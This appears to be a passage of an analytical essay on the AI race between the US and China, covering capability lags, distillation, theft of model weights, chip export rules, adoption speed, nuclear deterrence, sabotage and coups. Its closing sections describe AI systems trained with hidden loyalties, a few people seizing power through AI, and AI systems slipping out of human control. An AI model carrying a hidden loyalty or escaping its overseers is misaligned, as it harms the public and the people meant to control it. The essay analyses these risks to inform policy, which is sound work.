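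Another limitation is that the method measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, which may differ from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. AISI makes this point about April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded. The open models it tested in July had caught up with models from before the jumps, which does not show that they could make similar jumps themselves.

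A model can also score well on tests without being useful. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind when it appeared in January 2025, and its release made American technology shares fall. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think the open models of summer 2026 can do much of the programming that has made Anthropic rich.

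How far China's AI models lag behind America's depends on what they are used for. Before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American officials and executives took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 then beat Anthropic's Fable 5, which was about a month old, in a test of building web pages. But in the same month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it was significantly worse at hacking than the newest leading models.

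Some errors are in the opposite direction. AISI did not optimize its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. More importantly, the best open model is often not the leader's closest rival. Anthropic's closest rivals are OpenAI and Google, whose models are also closed.

### How often the lead changes

The leading American companies often overtake one another. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, and it scored 156.6 on Epoch AI's general index, just above the 155.9 of OpenAI's two-week-old GPT-5.3 Codex. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.4, and the Pro version scored 157.7. These differences are well within the margin of error, so the two companies were about level.

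In November, first place on the Artificial Analysis index depended on how much the tester was willing to spend. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 at its longest thinking setting. At its next setting down, it tied with the other top models at 62, according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The lead moves between companies much more easily than between countries. Every model that has topped Epoch AI's general index since 2023 came from the United States. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, 18 points behind Fable 5.2. The leading American company may therefore be only weeks ahead of its nearest competitor, while the United States is months ahead of China. A lead of a given number of months is also a larger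 gap in capability than it used to be, because the top score on Epoch AI's index has grown almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before.

### How rivals catch up

A follower usually has far less computing power than the leader. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines what could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. To narrow the gap, a follower needs methods that help it more than they help the leader, since methods that help both equally leave the gap unchanged.

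The easiest way to copy a rival's model is to read what the rival publishes, or to infer its methods from what it reveals. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model in 2024, several competitors built their own within months, some of them using several times less computation for training. But an imitator still has to run experiments to learn which details matter, then train for perhaps three months while the leader moves on. Leaders also read followers' papers, and open models are especially easy to learn from.

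Researchers carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. The heads of Moonshot and of Tencent's AI research both returned to China from the United States. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that such cases are unrepresentative. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as the leading American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. Qian is right that there is no general exodus, but counting people is a poor way to measure how much knowledge leaks, because one engineer who knows why a training run succeeded may help a rival more than a hundred who do not.

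A follower can also train its model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. When developers trained smaller models on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the larger ones kept more of its ability. On a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. About 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, can be enough for this kind of training. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from it. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes a tenfold gap in computing several times smaller but does not close it.

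People disagree about how much Kimi K3 owed to distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that distillation can explain only a small part of Kimi's strength, and credits Moonshot with good work on data, algorithms and training. Kimi's weakness at hacking could have come from distillation, since a copied model would be weak at tasks that the original refuses to do for customers, or from Moonshot spending little effort on hacking.

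A follower can distil only a model it can use, so a leader can prevent distillation by keeping its model private. Leaders that sell access can still make copying harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and several companies now hide their models' chains of reasoning.

The last method is theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in a little over two hours. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted the parameters publicly online. In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo and colleagues (2024) listed 38 ways to steal such a file from a developer, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws. They thought a determined effort by a leading state would be very hard to stop.

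Stealing a model could end a rival's lead overnight, which reading papers could not, and it is the only one of these methods that works fully on an unreleased model. The thief would still need enough chips to run many copies. It would also lack the staff, data and unwritten knowledge that produced the model, so it might fall behind again when the victim finished the next one. But if the stolen model could do AI research by itself, it would supply much of that knowledge.

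### What slows them down

Access to chips is the main barrier for Chinese developers. American export rules keep the best chips from them, so for some time they rented them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. In November 2026 the United States tightened the rules on renting. Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases as a result, and Tom's Hardware expects the Chinese lag to grow to as much as nine months. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen*, also expect a wider gap in 2027. In September they had measured a performance gap of only 3 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a lag of many months and shows again how much the measured gap depends on the choice of test.

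China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that electricity cannot replace missing chips and memory. It only lowers the cost of running less efficient hardware. China may eventually make enough good chips of its own, but Epoch AI thought in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years and would not predict beyond that.

Bloomberg's analysts expect the Chinese AI industry to lose cash until at least 2030. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may gain a lasting technical advantage by training directly on their users' reactions. A company that publishes its model for others to run sees fewer of those reactions.

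These barriers keep the number of leading developers small, but they don't keep any particular level of ability scarce. The first known model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations appeared in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, or 61 in its most conservative scenario. Better methods also make each level of ability cheaper to reach. In 2025 Epoch AI found that free, downloadable models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the best models of a year earlier or less. An owner therefore stays ahead only if it keeps improving its models.

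### A billion users

AI has gained users extraordinarily fast and now has more than a billion, but many of them use it very little, so the number of users is a misleading measure of adoption. In a 2024 survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, nearly 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has grown since then, and today's models are far better.

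The boom in data centre construction is also a poor guide to AI's effect on the economy, because construction counts towards a country's output even if nobody uses the machines inside. The effect of using them should appear in productivity, which is output per hour of work. But the statistics may miss some of the benefit, since a free answer to a medical question adds nothing to measured output.

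Even heavy use of AI does not always lead to more finished work. When AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck can move to later stages such as testing. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month, and AI raises its supply of new ideas from ten a month to twenty. After a year it has 120 untested ideas and has run no more experiments than before. It may still have learned more, because it could choose the better half of its ideas to test, but how much more depends on how well its researchers can tell which ideas are better.

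People are also bad at estimating how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The models have improved greatly since then, but there is no reason to think that people's estimates have become more accurate.

### The case that adoption sets the pace

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best-known explanation of why wide use need not bring rapid change. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades. They describe three stages, in which methods are invented, developed into useful products and then adopted. Each stage has its own speed, and a breakthrough in methods does not make adoption faster. For example, factory owners gained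 little when they just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, missed about two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in hospitals. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, and they would be cautious about even a much better program until they had evidence that it worked.

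In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly argues that nations gain more power by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and was strong in electrical engineering. But the United States became the leading economy, in Ding's account, largely because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools and interchangeable parts to one industry after another. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States stayed ahead by using computers in far more kinds of business.

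If Ding is right, a three-month lead at the top of a ranking matters little compared with cheap models that many companies can use. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can choose among hundreds of models, were all open-weight models from China. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) explains that most corporate work does not need the smartest model. OpenRouter's ranking exaggerates China's share, because most customers of the big American companies buy from them directly.

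Ding's examples are about economic leadership over several decades. They are weaker evidence about sudden military power, which a country may gain from a technology that has only one user and never spreads through its economy, as with the atomic bomb.

### When the machines do the adopting

Forecasters who expect rapid change argue that AI could spread faster than electricity did because it could help companies adopt it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. To adopt today's AI, a company has to find suitable tasks, connect the model to its records, check the results and retrain its staff, and people do nearly all of this. A system that could do everything a good employee does on a computer could take over most of these steps. It could start as a new employee does, by reading the files and asking questions. Ding's argument would change as well, because copies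 of the system could do the work of the scarce engineers who spread a technology.

This reply works well where the obstacle to adoption is knowledge or effort, but less well where it is permission. A superhuman AI might design a hospital's new system in an hour, but the hospital would still have to decide who is liable for the system's errors, and a regulator might still require a trial that follows patients for two years. New companies built around AI could avoid much of the reorganisation, but they too would need licences, premises and customers who trust them. Slow adoption so far is therefore weak evidence of how long the technical work will take in future, and better evidence of how long the institutional delays will last.

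In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (April 2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues separate disagreement about how fast AI will gain abilities from disagreement about how fast it will transform society. They add that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions from the same data. In one survey they discuss, the median forecast from AI researchers was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

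Sarma and colleagues interpret the later date as including economic deployment, but the survey's instructions were to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption. The 69-year difference is therefore poor evidence that adoption takes that long. Much of it may come from asking about tasks in one question and occupations in the other.

It is still useful to separate how fast AI's abilities grow from how fast people adopt it, because the two speeds can combine in different ways. If abilities grow quickly and adoption is slow, a few owners could have extraordinary systems while ordinary life and most of the economy stay much as they are today, and rivals would be poorly prepared. If both are fast, the world changes sooner and more people have the means to resist a would-be ruler.

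Some uses of a new model don't depend on anyone else adopting it. An AI company can use the model for its own research the day it finishes training, and the discoveries about cryptography required no customers. Attackers can also move quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned security fixes for six versions of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per version.

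An owner who wanted power rather than sales could therefore ignore most of what Narayanan, Kapoor and Ding describe. But without customers, it would need someone else, most likely a government, to pay for its chips every year.

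## A state that seeks dominance through superintelligence

If anyone can use a few superhuman machines to rule other countries, it is probably a state, because a government can pay for chips without selling anything and already has soldiers, spies and police. It would have to overcome nuclear-armed rivals before they built similar machines.

### Gubrud's warning

In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud examined how assemblers and "artificial general intelligence" might upset the balance between nuclear powers. The paper contains the earliest known use of that phrase, now usually shortened to AGI. He used it to mean a system that matches or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind.

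Cold War strategists called an arms race unstable if a country could gain a significant advantage by building weapons faster than its rival, and a crisis unstable if a country could gain one by moving first, for example by attacking. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive an attack and retaliate, neither extra warheads nor a first strike offered much hope of victory. Gubrud thought self-copying machines would bring back both kinds of instability.

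In his example, a replicator copies itself in about fifteen minutes. A country that began to rearm an hour after its rival would be four doublings behind and have a sixteenth as many weapons until both ran short of materials, perhaps within a day. The two forces would also mingle at sea and in orbit. Opposing machines would get closer together as their numbers grew, so a country that attacked everywhere at once could do much of its damage before the other side's machines responded.

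AI could have much the same effect without assemblers, though more slowly, because a production system that needs no people can in principle build another one. Gubrud also pointed out that human weakness had limited the Cold War arms race, because engineers got tired and went home, and people resisted being herded into senseless wars. An automated war machine would not be limited in these ways.

He nevertheless thought it unlikely that any country would get far enough ahead to disarm the rest. Developing the machines early is expensive, so even a huge national project would gain a lead of a few years at most. Nuclear weapons would still deter attacks until the new machines were very refined, and even then politicians might not dare to attack a large arsenal. But governments would fear that a rival might get that far ahead, which he considered the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.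 A few machines might therefore lead to a war without being enough to win it.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive lead

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known argument that one country could use superintelligence to dominate the others. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. By his count, the ground war lasted 100 hours, 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

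If a century of progress takes only a decade, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of progress at the ordinary speed, similar to the gap in the Gulf War, but a lead of three months equals only two and a half years. Aschenbrenner therefore needs a different argument for his claim that a lead of months could be decisive. Like Bostrom, he supposes that AI might pass from human level to far above it before any rival catches up. The leader might then win before building very much, for example by using superhuman hacking to shut down the rival's armed forces.

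Gubrud had drawn the opposite lesson from the same war. He thought Iraq was a poor example of an equal opponent, because it was outnumbered and had no allies to call on and few resources. Aschenbrenner thinks the two armies were about the same size, but the comparison has other weaknesses. The coalition spent months moving its forces into position almost undisturbed, then bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground attack. It already had large numbers of advanced weapons and crews trained to use them. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

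### What a victory would take

For a government to get from superintelligence to lasting dominance over nuclear powers, all of the following would have to happen:

1. It builds a superintelligence before any rival does, and keeps control of it.
2. Nobody steals the model or the methods behind it.
3. The superintelligence finds a way to disable every nuclear force that could retaliate.
4. The government builds whatever this requires and puts it in place before a rival notices or catches up.
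5. The attack works the first time, against all the targets at once.
6. The government then stops every other country from rebuilding, for as long as it means to dominate.

If each of the six steps had an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of all six succeeding would be about 26 per cent. The steps are not really independent, because a system able to design the attack would also help to prepare and hide it. It could do much less about a thief who already had a copy of it or a rival who attacked early. The United States never completed the fourth step during its atomic monopoly because it had too few bombs and bombers in place.

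### Disarming a nuclear power

Aschenbrenner thinks that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, that very small drones could sabotage weapons on the ground, and that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each missile the enemy fired. Gubrud imagined much the same in 1997.

As an example of what missile defence can already do, Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped a reported 99 per cent of about 300 missiles and drones. Although excellent against ordinary explosives, that rate would let about three through, which would be terrible if they carried nuclear warheads. The table shows the chance that no warhead reaches its target if the attacker has the same independent chance of stopping each one, on the ground or in the air.

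| Warheads the rival has | Stops 99% | Stops 99.9% | Stops 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 98% |
| 600 | 0.2% | 55% | 94% |
| 1,500 | Less than one in a million | 22% | 86% |

Britain has a little over 200 warheads, China had about 600 in 2025, and Russia and the United States each keep 1,500 or more long-range weapons deployed. In a real attack, failures to destroy warheads would also come in groups, since an attacker who lost track of one submarine would miss the dozens of warheads aboard it.

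The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House. A disarming strike would be extremely complicated and impossible to rehearse against the real target, and the defender could thwart it with decoys, random movements, offline computers and other ways of delivering a bomb. He also argues that even a state with an overwhelming economy and conventional army could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

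Nobody can prove this about a system far more intelligent than its opponents, which might find a method nobody has thought of. But the attacker's leaders would be risking their own cities on an untried method, against defences that the enemy could change on the morning of the attack. A superintelligence could simulate the attack, but the simulation would be only as good as its information about those defences. Fearon's argument is strong for a cautious government, but weaker for one that is reckless or believes it is about to lose its own deterrent.

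Rivals could also protect themselves with old technology. Gubrud estimated that countries such as China and India could each build tens of thousands of warheads in a decade or so. They could respond faster by preparing to launch at the first sign of attack, which would make a disarming strike harder but an accidental war more likely.

### How much the leader could build in time

Aschenbrenner thinks robots could raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year. At 30 per cent, an economy doubles in about 2.6 years and is almost 14 times its original size after ten. It would then be far larger than a rival that started at the same size and grew by 5 per cent a year. But the faster-growing economy would expand by only 14 per cent in the first six months. Building the billions of drones in his scenario would therefore require a lead of many years. A government with a lead of months would have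 to rely on software, a fairly small number of new machines, or existing factories that it could convert quickly.

Assemblers could remove this limit by multiplying in hours. One of Gubrud's worst cases was nanotechnology arriving after advanced AI, because AI could speed up its development and leave the world little time to adjust. If assemblers are possible at all, they now seem likely to arrive after advanced AI.

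Some of the preparations would be hard to hide. Satellites can photograph data centres, the power lines that supply them, and factories, although a drone factory may look much like one that makes vacuum cleaners. A cyberattack needs no factory and is much easier to conceal, but it is difficult to test because a trial on the enemy's systems might reveal it.

The leader would have to protect its model throughout this time. Aschenbrenner himself thought that, with 2024 security, China could easily steal the key methods or the model. China could then start its own intelligence explosion, and might overtake the United States if it took fewer precautions.

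The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a related problem. He thinks that if developers built very powerful AI and then delayed using it for safety's sake, there is a good chance that someone would leak or steal the systems or the techniques, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. For example, if thieves had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding each month, they would have about a 26 per cent chance over a six-month delay. The delay may still be worth it, since Christiano expects that a rapid intelligence explosion would probably end with people losing control of the AI. He puts the chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year at one in three if there is no slowdown.

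### Sabotage by rivals

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a project that threatened to dominate them rather than wait to be attacked. Such a project endangers other countries even if its owner keeps control of the superintelligence, because the owner may be able to disarm them. If the owner loses control, everyone is at risk.

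The sabotage could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If that failed, a rival could bomb the data centres or the power stations that supply them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They think the great powers are already in this standoff.

Deterring a rival from building superintelligence differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A country with submarines at sea can retaliate even after an attack has destroyed its cities, so it can wait until it is certain. But if it waits until a rival has a working superintelligence, it may be too late to respond, so it has to act while the evidence is still ambiguous.

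This is Jason Ross Arnold's main criticism in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Foreign governments can count buildings and estimate how many chips they hold, but a better training method might let a project leap ahead with the chips it already has. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the main danger sign is AI research that runs almost without people. This would be hard to detect from outside. Even with internal data from Anthropic, METR's assessors could only roughly estimate how much AI had sped up the company's research. A foreign intelligence agency might have even less information when it has to decide whether to bomb a facility.

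Good spies would make the judgement easier. The tight security that Aschenbrenner recommends would protect the leading state's advantage, but a frightened government that cannot see what its rival is doing may assume the worst. The political scientist Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government might attack because it thinks its rival will soon be capable of a disarming strike, even if such a strike is impossible.

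Sabotage also might not work for long. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that MAIM would deter less reliably than nuclear retaliation. The Stuxnet cyberattack, which broke about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, delayed the Iranian programme by between a few months and two years. A few months might matter a great deal in a close AI race, but the saboteur would probably have to keep attacking. Physical attacks would do more damage, but they would be acts of war if carried out on the territory of a nuclear power.

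Mueller points out that a victim cannot easily deter covert sabotage, cyberattacks or assassinations by threatening punishment, because it may never learn who carried them out or may punish the wrong country. MAIM gives a government that seeks dominance good reason to expect interference, but it is much less convincing as a system for keeping the peace.

Sarah Kreps, who also contributed to the RAND volume, thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. A faster, more open race might therefore be safer than a slow, secretive one. But racing discourages openness. Even Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence, and governments in an arms race would have stronger reasons for secrecy than a company does.

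### Why a decisive prize makes the race dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumption that would justify a race to superintelligence also makes the race dangerous. The United States has a strong military reason to race only if superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. If governments understand this, a country that is about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack before it does. A system able to defeat a great power would also be disastrous if its owners lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to prevent this. If they keep control, the few people in charge could escape the checks that a democracy relies on. If superintelligence turns out to be less powerful, these dangers are smaller, but so is the military advantage of building it first.

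Katzke and Futerman conclude that the great powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that everyone held back but will race if it expects the others to. Suppose a country values shared restraint at 8. It values racing alone at 6, because it would win but might lose control of the AI or provoke a war. A two-sided race is worth 2, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 8p and racing is worth 6p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one half. But if racing alone were worth 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did. Much of the dispute is about whether 6 or 10 is closer to the truth, which depends mainly on how hard a superintelligence would be to control.

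Aschenbrenner doubts that restraint could last. Once both governments understood what superintelligence could do, each would know that the other could break a treaty and get far ahead within months. He thinks the only realistic hope is for an alliance of democracies to get well ahead and then use part of that lead for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* reports that Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, also wants the United States to build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first.

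The lead may be too short for this plan. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, so a six-month pause would use up nearly all of the lead. The pause would also have to cover every leading American company, since some of them are only weeks apart. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the RAND volume that competition is already making companies cut corners on safety and security. If so, racing to stay ahead reduces some of the safety that the lead is supposed to provide.

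In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a more basic doubt about whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. They think cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much less risk. Their conclusion depends on countries being able to check that others are keeping an agreement, which is what Aschenbrenner is most sceptical about.

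### How a leader could reassure its rivals

A leading state that wants to avoid an attack has to convince its rivals that it won't use its advantage to disarm them. A promise is weak evidence, because the state could break its word as soon as it was strong enough. Fearon described this problem in 1995 as one of the main reasons rational governments go to war. The leading state would have to give something up now or limit what it could do later. Mueller suggests openness and agreements to share technology, which would give rivals more reason to accept the state's lead than to attack it.

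For example, the leader could let foreign inspectors measure how much computing power its largest projects used, or give rivals access to models that could help with medicine and industry but not with weapons research. Either step would reduce its lead. Inspection could also show a rival what to sabotage.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND volume, think AI is unusually difficult to inspect because civilian and military systems are often identical. Inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel", which would require military systems to be recognisably different from civilian ones, for instance by running on separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from large markets. Such rules could make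 military drones easier to count, but they would do little about a general model that can both write invoices and plan a cyberattack.

Gubrud was most frightened by the number of weapons that automated factories could make, an easier target for arms control because inspectors could check that nobody was making them. He wanted countries to agree on this before any confrontation began, but noted that the public cares least about arms control when nations are at peace. His inspections would help against a leading country that planned to outbuild everyone over several years, but they would not reveal an attack that consisted mostly of software.

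### Companies and small groups

A state that dominated the world might itself be controlled by very few people. Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, points out that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers. Ball leads an OpenAI team that studies how free societies should adapt to AI, but the essay gives only his own views. He argues that autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers and police, software could do much of the officials' work, and the state could get its revenue from data centres instead of wages. A government would then have much less need to bargain with its citizens.

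Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could exploit this. Institutional leaders could replace staff who might refuse an illegal order with AI workers loyal only to them. Someone could also train a hidden loyalty into systems that other people then adopt. A few people might have sole access to AI that surpassed the best human experts at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects, and established democracies are also at risk. The report recommends, among other measures, that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would make it harder for one hidden loyalty to reach every system.

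*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post in Forethought's newsletter by the LessWrong user nonplus, estimates a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. If the first condition had a 60 per cent chance and the second an even chance, the chance of all three together would be about 7 per cent. The remaining 93 per cent would include futures in which AI systems take control themselves.

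Most of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. The first is close to the outcome Aschenbrenner fears most. The second can begin without foreign conquest, because the leader already commands an army and the company supplies the AI.

Routes led by a company alone add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government. Cotra thinks an intelligence explosion could give the leading company unprecedented power, but the government could see this happening and has the means to stop it. The events of autumn 2026 partly support this view. AI companies reportedly paused much of their work on cryptography when the National Security Agency asked them to. But the agency knew about the weaknesses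 because the companies had told it, and a company that planned to seize power would keep such a discovery to itself.

The author gives wide ranges for these numbers and says that they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can make the guesses consistent, but it cannot test them. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* similarly warns that policymakers may mistake estimates of human extinction for the results of a validated method, though no such method exists. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because readers can debate the reasons behind it. Anyone who doubts that governments can tell what their AI companies are doing has reason to put the company routes well above 8 per cent.
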